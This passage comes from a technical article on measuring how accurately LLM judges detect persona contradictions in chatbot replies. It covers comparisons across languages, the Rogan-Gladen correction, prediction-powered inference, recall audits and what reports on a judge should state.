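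Their results by class are still useful. On faults of common sense and empathy, the two weakest judges had an F1 above 0.95 for dialogues without the fault and below 0.20 for dialogues with it. But the human labels are too uneven for comparing languages. Agreement about incoherence, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa), was 0.59 in English and 0.24 in Portuguese, and German and Spanish had only one annotator each. Mendonça and colleagues also advise caution about such comparisons.

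#### When "yes" changes its meaning

A gap between languages can also come from how a program reads the judge's answer. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) draws on 1.1 million answers to moral questions, collected from eight models in six languages. The opening "yes" or "no" conflicted with the rest of the sentence in 3.3% of replies to plain questions, such as whether an act was wrong. For negative questions ("Wasn't it wrong?"), the rate was 31.3% when a fixed rule decided what "yes" meant.

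Even with plain questions, every model was biased towards "no" in every language, though the size of the bias varied by model and language. If a judge that answers "yes" for a contradiction, like the one used by Abdulhai and colleagues, has the same bias, it will pass too many replies, and more in some languages than in others. Asking half of the questions the other way round ("Does this reply fit the persona?") would reveal the bias.

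Translating the judge's instructions seems to matter less. Liu and colleagues found that it changed Jev's balanced accuracy on the exam questions from 89.39% to 89.21%, and Chung and Freienthal saw almost no change with Estonian instructions. A developer can therefore keep one English prompt for all languages, which removes one possible source of differences.

### How to compare languages fairly

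A useful report gives the four counts for each language, along with recall, specificity and their confidence intervals. In the invented example, the 95% interval for recall is 0.19 to 0.44 in Language A and 0.55 to 0.65 in Language B. Language A's interval is much wider because it has only 50 contradictions, but the two intervals don't overlap, so the judge almost certainly misses a larger share of contradictions in Language A. The specificities of 0.97 and 0.95 have overlapping intervals, roughly 0.96 to 0.98 and 0.93 to 0.96, so their difference is only weak evidence that the judge's specificity varies by language.

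Any accuracy figure should appear beside the never-flag baseline for the same language, which is 95% in Language A and 60% in Language B.

The developer should choose the common base rate for standardised figures before seeing the results, because the choice can change which language scores higher. A rate close to the one expected in use is the most informative. If that rate is unknown, a table for several rates is safer than a single figure. Precision can be standardised in the same way. At a base rate of 10%, it is 0.53 in Language A and 0.57 in Language B, a much smaller gap than the one between the recalls of 0.30 and 0.60.

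Standardising corrects for how many contradictions each test set contains, but not for how hard they are to spot. Using translations of the same items helps with this and makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose a developer translates 200 contradictions into both languages. The judge catches 100 of them in both versions, 30 only in Language B and 10 only in Language A. Its recall is 0.65 in Language B and 0.55 in Language A. With separate sets of 200 contradictions, this difference would be about two standard errors, barely distinguishable from noise. With matched pairs, the comparison depends only on the 40 items where the verdicts differ, and a split of 30 to 10 is more than three standard errors from an even split.

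Translation can still change the right label. If someone asks a vegetarian "Don't you eat meat?", she would normally answer "No" in English. In Japanese, as Huang and colleagues explain, *hai* ("yes") after a neutral negative question confirms the negative, so she would answer *hai*. A word-for-word translation of her "No" would mean that she eats meat, contradicting her persona. Cultural references can also change meaning. Mendonça and colleagues note that "funk" usually means *funk carioca* in Portuguese and 1960s American funk in English, so a reply about a favourite funk singer might fit a persona in one language and conflict with it in the other. Native speakers therefore need to relabel the translated items, and the developer should drop pairs whose labels no longer match.

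Translated contradictions also differ from the ones a chatbot makes when it writes in each language. A judge could have the same recall on translated items in English and Javanese but miss more of the chatbot's own contradictions in Javanese, if those were subtler or hidden in broken sentences. A developer choosing a judge for Javanese also needs a sample of the chatbot's own Javanese replies, labelled by Javanese speakers who follow the same written rule as the annotators in the other languages.

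## Estimating the true rate and auditing the judge

The share of replies that a judge flags can differ from the share that contradict the persona, because the flagged replies include false alarms and leave out the contradictions that the judge misses. If the invented judge, with a recall of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, flags 8% of a chatbot's replies, then about 5.5% of all the replies contradict the persona.

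The figure comes from the flag-rate formula used earlier to compare chatbots, where *x* is the true share of inconsistent replies, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate:

*y* = *r* × *x* + *f* × (1 − *x*).

Solving for *x* gives

*x* = (*y* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the invented judge, it gives (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or 5.5%. At that rate, 10,000 replies would include 545 inconsistent ones, which produce 327 true flags, and 9,455 consistent ones, which produce 473 false alarms. The total is 800 flags, which matches the 8% flag rate used in the formula.

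This judge's misses and false alarms cancel out when 11.1% of replies are inconsistent. The flag rate overstates the true rate below that point and understates it above.

### When the corrected rate is negative

A flag rate of 4% gives a corrected rate of (0.04 − 0.05) / 0.55, or −1.8%, which is impossible. The judge should flag 5% of replies even if the chatbot never contradicts its persona, so one of the numbers in the formula must be wrong.

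With 1,000 replies, chance could reasonably explain a count of 40 flags. A perfectly consistent chatbot would receive 50 on average, and 40 or fewer about 8% of the time. With 10,000 replies, 400 flags would be more than four standard deviations below the expected 500, so the judge's false-alarm rate on these replies must be below 5%. The gold set may have been too small to estimate that rate precisely, since five false alarms among 100 consistent replies fit any rate from about 2% to 11%. Or its consistent replies may have been harder to judge than the chatbot's.

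In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026), four language models recommended films, and a judge decided whether each title existed in the catalogue. The judge flagged between 0.6% and 2.7% of each model's titles as missing, and after correction three of the four rates were negative. Ravikumar attributes this to the gold set, which contained only three missing film titles. The published figures suggest that the cause was instead the judge's estimated false-alarm rate, which was higher than three of the four flag rates. That estimate was 2.5%, apparently from one false alarm among 40 genuine titles, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere between about 0.4% and 13%.

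Impossible values can also come from applying the formula to the wrong quantity. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied it to the judges' own accuracy instead of a share of replies. Of the 35 corrected values, 30 exceeded 100%, and 28 of those had confidence intervals entirely above 100%, which rules out chance as the explanation. When the formula is misapplied this way, a judge that is equally accurate on both classes gets a corrected value of exactly 100%, however inaccurate it is.

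Some programs, including the one Lee and colleagues provide, replace negative results with zero. This avoids printing an impossible figure but hides the warning, so a developer should check the original value first.

### How uncertain a corrected rate is

With the inconsistent reply as the positive class, Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance of the corrected rate is

[*y*(1 − *y*) / *n* + *x*² × *r*(1 − *r*) / *m*₁ + (1 − *x*)² × *f*(1 − *f*) / *m*₀] / (*r* − *f*)²,

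where *n* is the number of replies the judge has assessed, *m*₁ the number of inconsistent replies in the gold set and *m*₀ the number of consistent ones. The first term shrinks as the judge assesses more replies, which is cheap. The other two shrink only with more human labels. All three are divided by the square of Youden's J, so a weak judge makes every source of error worse.

Suppose the invented judge flags 8% of 10,000 replies, and the gold set has 100 replies of each class. The corrected rate is 5.5%, with a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, nearly all of it from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. Lee and colleagues' 95% confidence interval, which adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count to improve accuracy in small samples, runs from 0% to about 12%. From such a gold set, we can conclude little more than that contradictions are not very common. *Validating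 the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) similarly reports that its 48 labelled items per condition were too few for a precise corrected figure.

In simulations with a recall of 0.7, a specificity of 0.9 and 200 gold labels, Lee and colleagues' intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled out.

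#### Dividing the labels between the classes

An even split between the classes wastes labels when contradictions are rare. Lee and colleagues recommend a ratio of inconsistent to consistent replies of about

*y* / (1 − *y*) × √((1 − *r*) / *f*).

They suggest first labelling about ten replies of each class to estimate *r* and *f* roughly, then using this rule to divide the rest of the budget. For the invented judge and 200 labels, the rule gives about 40 inconsistent and 160 consistent replies, and the standard error falls from 3.8 to 3.1 points.

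The rule assumes that both error rates are small, which isn't true of a judge that misses 40% of contradictions. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive a ratio without this assumption, which gives 23 inconsistent and 177 consistent replies. The standard error is 3.0 points, almost unchanged, so the exact split matters less than giving most of the labels to consistent replies.

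### When human labels alone are better

A developer who can pay for 200 human labels could skip the judge and simply label 200 random replies. The variance of that estimate is *x*(1 − *x*) / *m*, where *m* is the number of labels. Lee and colleagues compare it with the variance of the corrected rate when the gold set is a random sample of the same size and the judge has assessed an unlimited number of replies. For a judge whose recall equals its specificity, the correction is better only in these ranges:

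| Recall and specificity | Base rates at which judge plus correction is better |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | None |
| 0.90 | 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 | 6% to 94% |
| 0.99 | 1% to 99% |

By the same calculation, correcting the invented judge's flag rate does not beat using human labels alone at any base rate. At a base rate of 5.5%, the correction would need nearly four times as many labels to estimate the true rate as precisely.

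Real judges often fail this test too. Lee and colleagues tested seven on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. None passed at any base rate, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini passed.

Choi and colleagues had eight models judge each other's answers to exam questions. Using a judge and correcting for its errors required fewer labels than direct labelling in only 6 of 56 pairings on text questions, and in none on questions with images. The best pairing, GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, saved about 31% of the labels. A judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it would save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, but it would have required four times as many labels as direct labelling. GPT-5.5 answers about 81% of these questions correctly,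 so a judge that accepted every answer would have been about 81% accurate.

These comparisons leave out the work of finding rare replies for the gold set, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. At a base rate of 5.5%, finding the 23 inconsistent replies in the example above would mean labelling about 420 random replies. Labelling them would be enough to estimate the base rate directly, with a standard error of 1.1 points, compared with 3.0 for the corrected flag rate.

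### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, also combines many of the judge's verdicts with a few human labels, but it doesn't estimate recall or specificity. The developer has people label a random sample of replies, then subtracts the share they find inconsistent from the judge's flag rate on that sample. Subtracting this difference from the judge's flag rate for all replies gives an estimate of the true rate. If the judge flagged 8% of the sample and people found 5.5% inconsistent, the developer would subtract 2.5 points from the overall flag rate.

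A later version, PPI++, gives the judge a weight λ:

estimate = share inconsistent in the sample + λ × (flag rate overall − flag rate in the sample).

At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and at λ = 1, it is ordinary PPI. PPI++ sets λ to the value that should give the smallest variance. For a poor judge, that value is close to zero.

The table compares the methods for the invented judge at a base rate of 5.5%. It assumes a random gold set and a very large number of judged replies.

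| Method | Standard error with 500 labels | Labels needed to match 500 human labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.0 points | 500 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.0 points | 1,860 |
| PPI | 1.2 points | 660 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.9 points | 390 |

Only PPI++ improves on using human labels alone. It reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, here 0.46², or 21%. At a base rate of 1%, the correlation falls to 0.24 and the reduction to about 6%.

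Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with a random gold set PPI always has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best weight does at least as well as any other method of this kind in large samples. They also tested the methods on human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, labelling a tenth of the data. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. They did not compare these with intervals from the human labels alone. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 labels in each gold set would have given intervals of about 24 to 26 points, narrower than those from PPI++.

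*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains how PPI++ can do worse than human labels alone. The method's guarantee holds for large samples, but with few labels the developer has to estimate the weight from the same small sample, and errors in the weight add variance. For normally distributed data, the version that estimates the weight and the rate separately is worthwhile only if the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels exceeds 1 / √(*m*/2 − 2), where *m* is the number of labels. With the invented judge at a 1% base rate, this would require about 39 labels. That is far too optimistic for rare contradictions, because a random sample of 39 replies would contain no contradictions about two times in three. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found practically no benefit in a study of workers' ratings, where the judge's scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation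 and so could have cut the standard error by at most 4.3%.

### When the gold set differs from the replies

Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan-Gladen, because it works even when the gold set's base rate differs from the chatbot's. If half the gold set is inconsistent, the invented judge flags 32.5% of it, which is 17.5 points too low. PPI would add those 17.5 points to the chatbot's 8% flag rate and estimate that 25.5% of replies are inconsistent. Rogan-Gladen uses only the recall and false-alarm rate, so it still gives 5.5%.

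Their simulations show the same thing, with the true rate fixed at 50% and the gold set's rate varied from 25% to 75%. Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased, while PPI and two other methods were biased whenever the two rates differed. However, the simulations held the judge's error rates constant, and in practice these can change with the base rate.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines what happens when the error rates do change. Lee and colleagues' result makes it tempting to measure a judge's error rates on one chatbot and reuse them for the next, which saves labels. Fiedler derives the resulting error. If recall is higher by Δ*r* and the false-alarm rate by Δ*f* on the new chatbot's replies, its corrected rate is off by

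[*x* × Δ*r* + (1 − *x*) × Δ*f*] / J,

where J comes from the old chatbot. If the invented judge's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 6% on a new chatbot with 1% inconsistent replies, the corrected rate is 2.8%, because dividing by J turns the one-point change into an error of 1.8 points.

Fiedler's real example is more extreme. Gemma 3 12B answered 76.6% of biology questions correctly, and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 71.8%. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's reasoning (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38).

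| Method | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction increased the error in an already wrong estimate, and its interval made the result look more certain than it was. PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval also missed the true lead. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically equal and the judge's J didn't differ clearly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, but does not treat good values as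 a guarantee.

The source of the labels matters more here than the choice between PPI++ and Rogan-Gladen. Fiedler shows that if PPI++ uses labels from another chatbot's replies, the only weight that keeps it unbiased is 1/J, which gives the same result as Rogan-Gladen. A developer who can label a random sample of each chatbot's replies should use PPI++, or the human labels alone if there are few of them or the judge is weak. Rogan-Gladen is for cases where such a sample isn't available, and then the developer has to argue that error rates measured on other replies apply to the chatbot being tested. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured its judge's error rates on pairs of reviews that involved an AI reviewer, applied them to pairs of human reviews as well, and called the assumption "plausible but untested".

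Correction can also add enough noise to put models in the wrong order. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by win rate with GPT-4.1 as the judge. When 10% of the data had labels, the raw verdicts gave exactly the right order in 86% of trials, compared with 46% for the corrected rates. When 40% had labels, the corrected rates did better, with 75% compared with 61% for the raw verdicts. With two weaker judges, the raw verdicts almost never gave the right order, while the corrected rates did so in 37% and 40% of trials.

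### Why recall is costly to measure

All of this depends on knowing the judge's error rates, and recall takes a larger sample to measure than specificity. At a base rate of 1%, a random sample of 1,000 replies contains about ten inconsistent ones, so a recall of 0.8 has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 0.13. A developer who saw the judge catch eight of the ten could conclude only that its recall is probably between 0.49 and 0.94. The same sample contains about 990 consistent replies, enough to measure a specificity of 0.95 with a standard error of 0.007.

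Estimating recall with a standard error of 0.05 takes 64 inconsistent replies. How many randomly sampled replies people must label to find them depends on the base rate.

| Base rate | Random replies to label |
|---|---|
| 50% | 128 |
| 10% | 640 |
| 5% | 1,280 |
| 1% | 6,400 |

A perfect score on a small sample is weak evidence that a judge is accurate. *MemoReason* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with a human on all 200 test items, and gives a lower bound of 98.2% for the judge's hit rate on each class. That bound would require 200 items of each class, but the 200 were a mixture of both. If a sample contains ten contradictions and the judge catches them all, the lower bound for its recall is only 69%.

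Developers can save labels by checking only the flagged replies, but this measures precision and cannot measure recall, because every contradiction they find is one the judge caught. Ravikumar made a subtler version of this mistake in an early round of labelling. The human annotator chose from possible matches supplied by the program under test, so the matches it had missed never appeared. The program's measured recall was exactly 1.0 on the catalogue where it made the most errors. Ravikumar discarded the labels and started again with possible matches from a separate search.

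### A two-part audit

Auditing both recall and precision requires labels for flagged and unflagged replies. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes a method for document searches that draws a random sample from each group and scales each result up to the size of its group.

Suppose a judge has assessed 10,000 replies and flagged 775. People label 200 random flagged replies and 600 random unflagged ones.

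| | Replies | Labelled | Inconsistent among labelled | Estimated inconsistent in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 775 | 200 | 77 | 775 × 77/200 ≈ 298 |
| **Unflagged** | 9,225 | 600 | 13 | 9,225 × 13/600 ≈ 200 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 800 | 90 | 498 |

The invented judge has a precision of 77 / 200, or 0.385, and a recall of 298 / 498, or about 0.60. Its false-alarm rate is (775 − 298) / (10,000 − 498), or about 5%, and the base rate is also about 5%.

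Scaling up the labelled counts is essential because the developer labelled about a quarter of the flagged replies but only one in 15 of the others. Without scaling, the judge would seem to have a recall of 0.86 (77 of 90 contradictions caught) and a false-alarm rate of 17% (123 of 710 consistent replies flagged), and both figures would be wrong.

The estimate of recall depends heavily on the 13 contradictions people found in the sample of unflagged replies, each of which represents about 15 contradictions among all unflagged replies. If people had found 8, recall would be 0.71, and if they had found 18, it would be 0.52. Chance alone would produce a count that differs from 13 by 5 or more in about one audit in five. The 95% interval for recall runs from about 0.46 to 0.73, and roughly nine-tenths of the variance comes from the unflagged sample.

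Labelling errors matter for the same reason. If labellers wrongly marked 1% of the consistent unflagged replies as inconsistent, they would report about 19 contradictions instead of 13, and recall would appear to be 0.50. Having a second person check those few replies takes little work. The labellers also shouldn't know which replies the judge flagged. Ravikumar's labelling form showed the judge's verdict, and a later check on 59 items couldn't establish whether this had influenced the labels.

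The audit measures precision much better than a random sample of 800 replies would, with a standard error of 0.034 instead of about 0.06. For recall, the standard error falls only slightly, from about 0.077 to 0.069, but it can fall further if the judge gives grades. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends dividing the unflagged items by the classifier's score and sampling each group separately. In the graded example used earlier, 175 of the 200 missed contradictions are among the 1,600 replies graded 3, and only 25 are among the 7,625 with higher grades. Taking about 320 of the 600 labels from the first group and 280 from the second would cut the standard error of recall to about 0.05. The second sample would often contain no contradictions, but that wouldn't mean the group has none.

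This method stays unbiased even if the grades are poor, because people assign every label and the developer weights each group by its size. But dividing the labels badly among the groups can make the estimate less accurate than one from a simple random sample. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's exam answers, grouped by how confident the model was. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points when each group's share of the labels matched its size, and 4.6 points when every group got the same number. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points.

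An audit can also help estimate the contradiction rate in later batches. Because a quarter of the flagged replies have labels, it measures the false-alarm rate to within about half a percentage point. The Rogan-Gladen correction depends most on this rate when contradictions are rare. If the judge flags 8% of the next 10,000 replies, the corrected rate is about 5.5%, give or take nearly two points. That is almost as precise as an estimate from labelling 800 new replies, provided that neither the chatbot nor its users have changed in a way that affects the judge's error rates.

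### What a report on a judge should state

Readers can recalculate most other measures if a report gives the counts and explains where the labelled replies came from. For the audit above, such a report could read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Positive class and rule | Inconsistent reply: conflicts with the persona; silence about a trait doesn't count |
| How the gold set was sampled | 200 random replies from 775 flagged, 600 random replies from 9,225 unflagged |
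| Class counts | Flagged: 77 inconsistent, 123 consistent. Unflagged: 13 inconsistent, 587 consistent |
| Recall | 0.60 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.73) |
| False-alarm rate | 5.0% (4.5% to 5.5%) |
| Precision in this set | 0.385 (0.32 to 0.45) |
| Base rate in this set | 5.0% (3.8% to 6.2%) |
| Expected base rate in use | 1%, from a labelled sample of the new chatbot's replies |

Fiedler adds that reports using a judge to score chatbots should state whether the published rate is raw or corrected, and by which method, and whether the intervals cover uncertainty in the gold set as well as in the judged replies. Reports that compare chatbots should also state whether each had its own gold set and give the judge's error rates on each chatbot. When J is low or differs between chatbots, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the method that gives the most favourable result.

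Readers can use the expected base rate to recalculate precision for the new chatbot. Precision would be about 0.11 if the judge's error rates stayed the same.
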